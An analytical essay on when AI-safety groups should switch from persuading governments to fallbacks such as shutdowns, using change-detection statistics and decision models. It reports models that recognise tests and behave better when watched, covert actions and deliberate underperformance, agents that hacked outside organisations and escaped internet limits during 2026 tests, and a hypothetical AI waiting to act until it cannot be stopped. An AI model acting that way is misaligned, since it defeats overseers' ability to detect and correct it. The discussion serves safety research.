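Engineers now call the wider family of systems like this runtime assurance. The F-16 fighter has one that prevents crashes into the ground. It continually calculates the path of an emergency pull-up and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It takes control from the pilot only when there is almost no room left for the manoeuvre. The designers made it wait because pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

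The switching logic in these systems only has to track whether the backup can still work, without establishing that the main controller or the pilot has failed. Such a rule would be very attractive in AI strategy, where people may argue for years about whether diplomacy has failed. A group could keep trying to persuade governments and switch just before the shutdown was no longer possible.

But nobody knows the recovery region for an AI shutdown. No one can calculate whether a shutdown would still succeed after a rival builds two more data centres or trains a better model, the way engineers can write down equations for a cart or an aircraft. Rivals may also hide their hardware to put it out of reach. The backup is also untested, unlike the 747's control laws, which had carried passengers for many years. No one has ever shut down AI research around the world, even for a day, to find out what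 goes wrong.

The two cases also differ in whether a false alarm can be undone. After an unnecessary pull-up, the F-16's pilot takes back control, but a group that has destroyed its rivals' hardware cannot go back to diplomacy. The point of no return sets the deadline for the group's decision, but whether the group should switch also depends on how well persuasion is going.

### Preparing to respond

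A group may not be able to move E, but it can often shorten S by doing some of the work in advance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies have neglected this kind of preparation. Their policies concentrate on preventing harm through tests, limits on use and conditions for releasing a model. They contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. For example, the policies have no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. In a crisis, people would be holding the crucial conversations for the first time, or would not know how the others were reasoning.

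Other fields have arrangements that save time. International health rules require countries to report certain signals within fixed periods. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to agree on definitions during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a comparable system for AI, the Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants could also put up bonds, which they would lose if a trigger fired and they did nothing.

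Suppose the nine months in the earlier example consist of two months to agree on who is in charge, three to obtain legal powers, two to locate the hardware and two to switch it off. If officials settle the leadership and the legal powers beforehand, the lead time falls to four months.

| Month in which the fallback starts | Chance of being in time, 9-month lead time | Chance of being in time, 4-month lead time |
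|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 71% | 92% |
| 15 | 50% | 71% |
| 24 | 13% | 33% |

The latest that the group can start the fallback and still have 90% confidence moves from month 5.4 to month 10.4. The extra five months are useful even if the group never switches, because it can use them to work on the first plan.

The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha gives good reasons to expect resistance. Everyone would benefit from better preparation, but the companies that slow down or pay for standby capacity would bear most of the cost. Firms also like to stay vague about their triggers because it gives them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Without steady funding, the monitoring could shrink to occasional check-ins, too infrequent to give early warning.

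Uncertainty about the deadline can discourage preparation. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Contributions collapse when players don't know where the threshold for disaster lies, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. So it may be hardest to get people to prepare when E is most uncertain, which is also when a cautious group has to start earliest.

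### Plan A and its time limits

Fallbacks that depend on diplomacy also take time to arrange. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that their proposed halt would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. But they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

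The same limits apply to *AI 2040*, a more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit where Kokotajlo now works. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* sets out the group's "Plan A" as a scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

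Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s they let AI improve under a shared ceiling, then pause when it reaches roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Enormous numbers of these AIs, heavily guarded, work on alignment before anyone builds something more capable. The technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If that took 18 months and the deadline fell within the 12-to-36-month range used above, a programme that began today would have a 75% chance of being ready in time.

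Once the agreement is in force, another clock starts. Alexander gives three main reasons why the countries cannot take as long as they like.

The biggest danger is that the agreement collapses. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but have now expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. According to a passage of the scenario quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, "treaties can't last forever" and it is better for the race to resume soon under good conditions than later in chaos. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports an estimate by one of the scenario's co-authors that the deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 29% over the first five years and 75% over twenty.

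A secret project could also catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports that if China, for example, kept the other 1.5% and used them to train a military AI, it would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights*, by another member of the team, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. It puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on course to do so, at around 20% in the first ten years. These estimates come from people who helped write the plan, and there is no record of similar agreements to check them against.

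Hardware and algorithms also keep improving. A model that today needs a city-sized data centre might later run on a university department's equipment. Inspectors could then no longer verify an agreement, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades.

The scenario therefore argues that a complete halt probably wouldn't be safer, because even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that five years of well-directed safety research could reduce the danger far more than ten years of delay with AI stuck at a low level. This argument depends on the more capable AIs being controllable and useful for alignment research. If they aren't, the countries will have made the problem harder while the agreement was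 getting weaker.

Plan A also has a fallback in case the deal breaks down. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its computers rather than let the other seize them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that this fallback would have less and less time to work. The plan lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If someone broke the deal, they could use all that power for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have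 taken a year before this growth would therefore take about 15 days in 2033 (about 25 times faster) and about 15 hours in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

If the other side needs two days to detect the breach and one day to destroy the data centres, it would have time to spare in 2033 but would be far too late in 2040. Even in 2033 the margin is smaller than it looks, because the cheat could copy the improved model to a safe place before the intelligence explosion was complete. Davidson worries most that leaders would hesitate. Carrying out the threat would mean destroying chip factories and AI-run industry as well as data centres, and a few days of deliberation could make the attack too late. One remedy he suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would shorten the delay, but no human could then stop an attack triggered by a false alarm.

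He would prefer to stop building up hardware and let software improve slowly, which would make any explosion slower. Governments could add hardware later if they needed it, but would be very reluctant to destroy it once they had it. But software leaks to secret projects more easily, and he is not certain which route is safer. He remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

A group that keeps a unilateral shutdown in reserve would have to plan for all this even if its campaign succeeded. Under the rewritten trigger, the shutdown can never start once the United States and China have ratified an agreement. If that agreement has only an even chance of lasting ten years, the group needs a way to reactivate the trigger. It would also have to keep recalculating its lead time, because a shutdown that takes months would be useless against an intelligence explosion that takes hours.

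## Why evidence of failure tends to arrive late

A group can shorten its detection delay by meeting more often and resisting wishful thinking. But part of the delay comes from the evidence itself, and even a perfectly rational observer could not avoid that part.

### The price of avoiding false alarms

Suppose an AI developer counts the incidents in which its models break their instructions. The count normally averages one a week, but then the safeguards begin to fail and the average doubles. The developer sees only the weekly counts, not the underlying average. A week with three incidents is only weak evidence of a change, because about one normal week in twelve has at least that many. The developer may therefore need several weeks of counts to notice that the average has risen.

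Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and work on it began in factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart plotted measurements of a production process on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that his method used only the latest measurement, so it could be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time, in a procedure he called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum".

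CUSUM gives each week a score, which is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely that week's count would be if the rate had doubled, divided by how likely it would be if the rate had not changed. In this example, a week with *n* incidents scores 0.69*n* − 1, so a week with no incidents scores −1, a week with two scores 0.39, and a week with four scores 1.77. The developer keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

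Suppose the rate has just doubled and the next six weeks bring 2, 1, 4, 2, 0 and 3 incidents. The average is exactly two a week, but the total has only reached 2.3.

A high threshold makes false alarms rare but takes longer to reach. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) shows that a threshold equal to the natural logarithm of *N* guarantees an average of at least *N* observations between false alarms. If the developer will accept one false alarm in ten years, or 520 weeks, the threshold is ln(520), or 6.25. Once the rate has doubled, the total rises by an average of 0.386 a week, so it takes about 16 weeks to reach the threshold.

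The general approximation is

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation.

The numerator is how much evidence the developer requires before it raises the alarm. The denominator is how much evidence each new observation supplies, on average, after the change. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how easily an observer can tell the new pattern from the old one. For random counts whose average goes from *a* to *b*, it equals *b* ln(*b*/*a*) − *b* + *a*. The result of the division is in the same units as the observations, which here are weeks.

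In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. (He had a practical reason to care. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on the subject came out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.)

| Incidents per week after the change | Acceptable rate of false alarms | Delay from the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold (rough estimate) |
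|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One in 520 weeks | 16 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 2 | One in 52 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 1.5 | One in 520 weeks | 58 weeks | 28 weeks |

The last column is included because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. At ordinary false-alarm rates, the guaranteed threshold is stricter than necessary. A developer that lowered it until false alarms came once every 520 weeks on average would wait about 11 weeks instead of 16.

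In both columns, faint changes add much more delay than strict standards do. When the rate doubles, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about six weeks to the formula's delay, while halving the size of the rise adds 42 weeks. A developer that wants to find out sooner should therefore look for better evidence before it lowers its standard of proof. For example, it could also count minor incidents. If there are normally ten of those a week and they also double, the formula's delay falls from 16 weeks to less than two.

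Detection delays vary widely in practice. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to the moment when a language model starts making things up. The signal is very distinctive, so at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. By contrast, Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of their usual spread. The change is not visible in the plot, and a very good algorithm takes about 500 observations to detect it.

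A campaign to persuade governments might produce a dozen informative events in a year, and most of them will be ambiguous. In the earlier example, the deadline fell between 12 and 36 months away and the fallback took nine months. If a group's first plan failed today and it noticed at once, it would certainly finish the fallback before the deadline. Its chance of finishing in time would fall to 86% if it took 28 weeks to notice, and to 57% if it took 58 weeks.

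### Using the calendar as evidence

Lorden assumed nothing about when the change would come. The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev had earlier studied the case in which an observer has some idea in advance, such as a 2% chance each week that a working plan will fail. The observer can then count the passage of time as evidence. The formula for the delay in this case adds the expected rate of failure to the information per observation in the denominator, which shortens the delay.

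When observations give almost no information about whether a plan has failed, the best rule is to pick a date in advance and stop when it arrives. If the plan has a 2% chance of failing each week, the chance that it is still working falls below 10% after 114 weeks. An observer who will accept a 10% risk of a false alarm should stop then, regardless of what they have observed.

This is a deadline trigger, and it gives a better reason for using such triggers than impatience. A group with poor evidence can still set a sensible date if it has some basis for estimating how fast plans like this fail, though for a treaty on AI that estimate will be a guess.

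### Why AI evidence is weaker than the model assumes

CUSUM works best when the observer knows exactly what the data look like before and after the change. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, call this a known drawback, because the method performs worse when the data differ from the assumed pattern. They describe several remedies, such as running multiple CUSUMs in parallel, each designed to detect a different kind of change. Not knowing the pattern before the change also makes false alarms harder to control.

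AI developers rarely have a stable baseline. If customers use a model twice as much, incidents may double although the model is no less safe. If the developer hires more people to read the logs, they will find more incidents. When a new model comes out, the old baseline no longer applies. Diplomats have no baseline at all, because nobody has ever negotiated a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. They don't know how many months without progress a successful campaign normally includes.

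#### Systems that recognise a test

The model also assumes that the thing being observed doesn't react to the observer. A faulty factory machine doesn't start making good parts when an inspector stands next to it, but an AI system may behave better when it recognises a test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement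 came from the models recognising the tests.

The problem persists in newer systems. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment published in February 2026, lists models that behave differently in testing and real use as one of the new difficulties for safety testing.

In the incident example, suppose that failing safeguards would double the incidents in a weekly set of tests from one to two. If the model recognizes that it is being tested in half of the cases where it would newly have misbehaved, and behaves well in those, the developer sees a rise to only 1.5, and the delay given by the formula grows from 16 weeks to 58. If the model recognizes all of them, the tests contain no information about the change, and the developer could wait forever without detecting it.

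Hiding tests better would help, and so would monitoring real use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. But misbehaviour in real use does real damage.

#### Jumps between measurements

A developer that tests its models every few months can also miss a change that happens between two tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

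Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A tester who records only finished tasks would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, and would miss the steady improvement on individual steps.

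This is encouraging for anyone choosing an observable, since a finer measure gives earlier warning if testers know which steps matter. The damage may still come suddenly, because a criminal who needs all 20 steps gets little help from a model that can do only 80% of them.

### Harm that is already on its way

Some failures stay invisible for a while, however good the tests are. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, built an economic model of this, with climate change and pandemics in mind. They illustrate it with a skater who goes further and further out on thinning ice. At some point the ice cracks, and a little later it breaks. In their model, the planner can't see the crack and learns about the danger only if the ice breaks.

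In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner raises some quantity, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, without knowing the threshold that triggers a catastrophe. The catastrophe happens only after a random delay, so every new high is an experiment whose result may arrive much later. Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

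The formula is

legacy = 1 − (1 − *F*) ÷ *p*,

where *F* is the probability, judged before any of the experiments, that the highest level tried so far is over the threshold, and *p* is the probability, judged at the same point, that nothing would have happened by now.

Their paper isn't about AI, but it is easy to apply to a developer that releases increasingly capable models. Suppose that one release had a 30% chance of setting off a disaster, and that such disasters take five years to appear on average. After two years without a disaster, the chance that one is on the way has fallen only from 30% to 22%. If the average delay were one year, it would have fallen to about 5%. In this model, the longer disasters take to appear, the less reassuring two quiet years are.

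The legacy also builds up if the developer keeps releasing models. Suppose it releases a more capable model every year, each release has a 5% chance of triggering a disaster, and the average delay is again five years. If the developer still has a perfect safety record just after the tenth release, there is about a 23% chance that a disaster is already under way.

In the model, the delay is random, so a quiet period is always some evidence of safety. But a dangerous AI system that understood its position might wait to act until it could no longer be stopped. In that case, a developer should expect a long quiet period from a safe system and a dangerous one alike.

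Liski and Salanié find that the best response to a high legacy depends on whether cutting back would still reduce the damage. If it would make little difference, a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably coming should experiment more and enjoy the benefits while they last, which the paper calls fatalism. If cutting back would help a lot, the planner should cut sharply at once, then ease the cuts as years pass without a catastrophe. So the suspicion that a disaster has already begun is a reason to use a fallback only while the fallback can still limit the harm. Someone who thinks it can't may treat the same suspicion as a reason to experiment more.

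### Waiting for everyone to agree

When a group has to decide, rather than a single person or company, its members may all see the evidence and still wait for one another.

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* centres on this. It opens with a psychology experiment in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

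In Yudkowsky's reading, the students worry more about looking foolish if the others disagree than about whether there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are caused by drills or burnt toast, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that it is acceptable to leave.

He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, and that people will be able to dispute every sign of it until very late. Experts won't settle the matter, because even those who do the work can be badly wrong about how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's warning that people who hold back because the signs are disputed will "not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

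The replies show how hard it would be to agree on a signal. One sceptic thought that strong AI would need new theoretical ideas, beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks do. Someone with that view would watch for a theoretical breakthrough, and might still be waiting for one while systems became dangerous in some other way. Another reader, commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought people should invent something that works like a fire alarm, find a way to win without one, or change the circumstances.

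A written trigger is meant to serve as a fire alarm. If five judges have publicly agreed that the plan has failed once three developers have a certain capability and no treaty has been ratified, none of them has to be the first to declare failure. The trigger is still weaker than a fire alarm, because the judges' ruling carries weight only with people who accepted the trigger beforehand, whereas an alarm works on everyone in the building. It also doesn't cover signs of failure that nobody thought to write down.

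Yudkowsky's argument proves less than it may seem to, because he was writing about whether AGI is near, and people who disagree about that can still agree that a particular safeguard has failed. The students in the experiment were also strangers with no duty to look out for smoke. A company can hire people to report signs of failure, although they may also hesitate if a report would delay a valuable product.

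#### The evidence dilemma

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts early may impose costly rules that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for better evidence, it may act only after the harm has occurred.

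The British philosopher David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The two dilemmas make each other worse. The evidence dilemma delays detection further, and Collingridge's dilemma means that the response takes longer as the technology spreads. A government that learns of a failure late therefore also has more to do in response.

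Collingridge thought that decision-makers who can't foresee the consequences of their choices should favour ones they can easily correct, and should keep other options open. This advice favours reversible fallbacks, such as a temporary pause, over irreversible ones, for which strong evidence may never arrive in time.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long these delays are. An incident has at least three dates: when it happened, when the people responsible found out, and when they told others. Detection delay for a company ends when it discovers the incident, but for a government or a panel of outside judges it lasts until the incident is disclosed.

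| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September, to the government |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | May | By September | September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

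While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, without OpenAI's help and before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

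METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the incident. The evidence was this strong only because hundreds of agents were involved and there was an outside victim, and attribution still took a week.

Anthropic's cases took longer to come out. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches happened during wrongly configured evaluations going back to April, so the earliest was not made public for about three months or more. In early September the company disclosed a fourth incident, which made the July total out of date within about six weeks.

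In the Medicare case, roughly two months passed before anyone discovered the incident, and perhaps another month before the Australian government heard about it. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the second could have been much shorter without any new technology, because someone only had to tell the government. If outside judges are to decide whether a plan has failed, requiring developers to report incidents to them within days may help more than adding another test.

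The most recent case is more encouraging because the failure was discovered quickly. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped the run. The company had reported the incident by 25 September. OpenAI may have been watching more closely after a summer of bad publicity, but one quick discovery can't establish that.

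These five cases probably make discovery look faster than it is, because a list of known incidents leaves out those that are discovered later or never. For example, a list compiled in October can't include a June incident that takes six months to discover.

### Will weaker systems give early warning?

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) makes a serious case for expecting the warnings to come in time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it in reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster.

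Yudkowsky stressed that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they won't survive a failure with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano agreed, but argued that people can still learn from earlier tries. To deceive its developers well, a system has to know when they are watching, understand what they are looking for, and stay consistent for a long time. Systems will probably attempt deception before they are good at all three. The clumsy ones will get caught, and researchers can study them and test remedies.

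He also thought it would be hard for AI systems to hide what they can do, because developers train them to show as much ability as possible. Holding back makes a model do worse in training, so training tends to remove that behavior.

Yudkowsky answers that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A weak system that behaves well because it can't win might behave differently once it can, and no experiment on weak systems would reveal the difference. The disagreement is partly about how smoothly abilities grow. If systems get better at deception gradually, their attempts should fail visibly for a long period, but if a system goes from harmless to competent between two tests, that period could be very short or nonexistent.

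The 2026 incidents fit Christiano's expectations fairly well. Hundreds of agents misbehaved, investigators could reconstruct much of what they did and why, and nobody died. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. This resembles the reward hacking that developers had already seen in weaker models, and it looks more like a crude attempt to score well than long-term scheming. Companies also took the incidents as a warning and paused some of their work.

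But the incidents also show that a clumsy failure can go unnoticed. The Medicare case went undiscovered for months. Even a careless agent can go undetected that long if nobody looks at the right records. By Christiano's argument, the evidence will probably exist, but people still have to collect it.

In the tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025 models that were still clumsy in many ways could already recognise some of the tests and behaved better when they did. This is another difficulty for the hopeful view, because Christiano's early period of visible failures would be most useful if models misbehaved openly for a long time before they started hiding things. Visible misbehaviour and partial concealment are arriving together, so a falling incident rate is already hard to interpret.

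It is also unclear which plan these incidents count against. They are evidence that companies' safeguards are failing, which weakens the case for a strategy of careful development. But they may help a group trying to persuade governments, because frightening incidents make its argument more convincing. If such a group used the number of incidents as its trigger, it could abandon diplomacy just as diplomacy was becoming easier.

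Early warnings are enough only if the time between the first visible failures and the first system that can hide its failures is longer than the detection delay plus the fallback's lead time. With a 16-week detection delay and a nine-month lead time, the total is almost 13 months. If the breaches of April 2026 were the first clear warnings, systems would have to remain unable to hide their failures until about May 2027, and nobody has a good way to tell whether they will.

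## When acting now beats waiting for more evidence

If proof of failure may arrive after the fallback has stopped working, a group has a reason to use the fallback without waiting for it. Taken far enough, the same reasoning would justify using the fallback on the first day. The commenter on Critch's post feared this outcome, in which a plan to persuade governments first would "boil down to just Idea B", the unilateral shutdown. Simple arithmetic shows when that would happen.

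### What each choice costs

The comparison needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the first plan will fail
- *X*, the loss if it fails and nobody starts the fallback in time
- *K*, the expected cost of using the fallback
- *q*, the chance that a failure shows before the point of no return

(In the earlier comparison of persuasion with a shutdown, *p* was the chance that persuasion works and *q* the chance that the shutdown does. Both letters have new meanings here.)

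*K* includes the damage that a successful fallback does, the chance that the fallback doesn't work, and whatever other governments and companies do in response.

Acting now costs *K*. If the group waits and the first plan succeeds, it loses nothing. If the plan fails, the group pays *K* when it notices in time and *X* when it doesn't. So the expected cost of waiting is

*p*[*qK* + (1 − *q*)*X*],

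and waiting is better when

*q* > (*X* − *K*/*p*) ÷ (*X* − *K*).

With *X* set at 100, *K* is a percentage of the loss from a catastrophe. The table gives the value *q* must exceed for waiting to be the better choice.

| Chance that the first plan fails | Fallback costs 30 | Fallback costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | Waiting always better |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | Waiting always better |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
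| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

In the earlier comparison, switching was the better choice when persuasion had a 20% chance of success and the shutdown worked half the time. On this scale, a shutdown that works counts as a loss of 40 (it was worth 0.6 of a negotiated halt) and one that fails counts as a loss of 100, so *K* is 70. Once the comparison includes the option of using the fallback later, the group should keep persuading if it has a better than 42% chance of spotting failure in time.

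The formula assumes that the fallback's cost stays the same. Suppose instead that it rises from 30 to 50 while the group waits, because rivals spread out their hardware. If persuasion has a 50% chance of success, the group then needs *q* above 0.8 instead of 0.57.

### Adding false alarms

So far the group never abandons a plan that would have worked. Let *f* be the chance that the trigger fires although the first plan would have succeeded. Waiting then costs a further (1 − *p*)*fK*, and the condition for waiting becomes

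(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*K* > *p*(1 − *q*)(*X* − *K*).

The left side is the loss from needless fallbacks that the group avoids by waiting, and the right side is the extra loss from failures that it notices too late.

If the fallback carries a loss of 30 and the false-alarm rate is 20%, the required *q* rises from 0.57 to 0.66 when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is 0.9, it rises only from 0.95 to 0.96, because false alarms can happen only with a plan that would have worked, and this one probably won't.

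A group can usually lower *f* only by demanding more evidence, which also lowers *q*. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the group can choose between two triggers. A sensitive trigger catches 90% of failures in time but also fires in 40% of the cases where persuasion would have worked. A strict trigger catches 60% of failures in time and fires in 5% of those cases.

| | Fallback costs 30 | Fallback costs 60 |
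|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 60 |
| Wait with the sensitive trigger | 24.5 | 44 |
| Wait with the strict trigger | 29.8 | 39.5 |

With the less burdensome fallback, the sensitive trigger is clearly better, and a group that waited for the strict one would gain almost nothing. With the more burdensome fallback, the strict trigger is better, even though it misses four in ten failures.

### Does the plan boil down to Idea B?

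Acting now beats waiting for a pessimist who thinks that the fallback would do little harm and that the evidence will come late. Suppose someone gives persuasion a 5% chance, rates the harm from a shutdown at 20 and the harm from a failure spotted too late at 100, and expects to spot failure in time only half the time. The expected harm is 57 from waiting and 20 from acting. This person would need to be about 99% sure of a timely warning before waiting made sense, so the campaign to persuade governments has little bearing on their decision. Someone certain that persuasion will fail would learn nothing from trying it.

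The claim fails whenever *p* is below *K*/*X*. A group that puts the harm of a shutdown at 60 should keep persuading as long as the chance of failure is under 60%, even if it expects no warning. Between these cases, the choice depends on the quality of the evidence. A two-stage plan is also most useful there, because the group has good reason to start with persuasion but a real chance of having to stop.

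Two people can therefore endorse the same written plan and disagree about what it requires at the start. Critch's complaint that a company with such intentions frightens its rivals is a reason to think that *K* is high. A reader who shares his view of *K* can adopt the synthesis without Idea B, but one who thinks a shutdown would be quick and clean probably can't. The commenter was right to be suspicious of a plan that left these numbers out.

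### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have studied the value of waiting since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards.

Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and the wild valley it would flood is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The owners will learn which next year. Building now yields 60, and preserving the valley for good yields 50 on average. If the owners wait, they can keep the valley if it proves valuable, which yields 100, or otherwise build the dam, which yields 55 because the delay loses 5 in income. Waiting yields 77.5 on average, so they should wait. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment like this one *quasi-option value*.

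Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related theory for business investment. Pindyck (1990) pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed. A firm that can wait for news about prices or costs should therefore usually demand more than a small expected profit before it commits.

The value of waiting has an upper limit, even when the decision is as hard to reverse as an early shutdown. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that, for a choice between full development and none, option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the act-or-wait model, a perfect and timely warning would save (1 − *p*)*K* for a group that would otherwise act. If the fallback costs 30, this is 15 when persuasion has an even chance of working and only 3 when it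 has a 10% chance. A group that is pessimistic about persuasion therefore has little reason to wait, even if it accepts Arrow and Fisher's result about irreversible decisions.

The source of the information also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it arrives with time, whatever the owners do. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". A group trying to persuade governments learns mostly from the attempt, so if it announces the plan and then waits, it loses time and learns little.

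### When waiting is irreversible too

The dam's owners can still build next year if they don't build now, but a group that waits past the point of no return loses its fallback for good. Acting too soon can also be irreversible, because the group loses its first plan.

If *q* is 1, the group always notices failure in time, and waiting is at least as good as acting, as it is for the dam. If *q* is lower, irreversibility is a reason to wait, because a shutdown can't be undone, but also a reason to act, because a catastrophe can't be undone either. The group then has to estimate how strong each reason is.

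*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, cautions that delaying a decision creates an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful choice at that point. A group that plans to wait may lack all three. Its fallback may expire, its loss may be total, and its members may by then be too attached to persuasion, or too frightened, to have a meaningful choice.

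The result about delay is simplest for all-or-nothing choices such as the dam. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits today for benefits later.

The case for acting early is stronger when the action does less harm and is easier to reverse. Scher and colleagues argue that, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone trains such systems. In the model's terms, they expect *q* to be low and so want to act early. That is reasonable for a negotiated limit on training, which governments could loosen if the fears proved exaggerated. The same low *q* is a much weaker reason to wreck other people's data centres, because *K* is so much higher.

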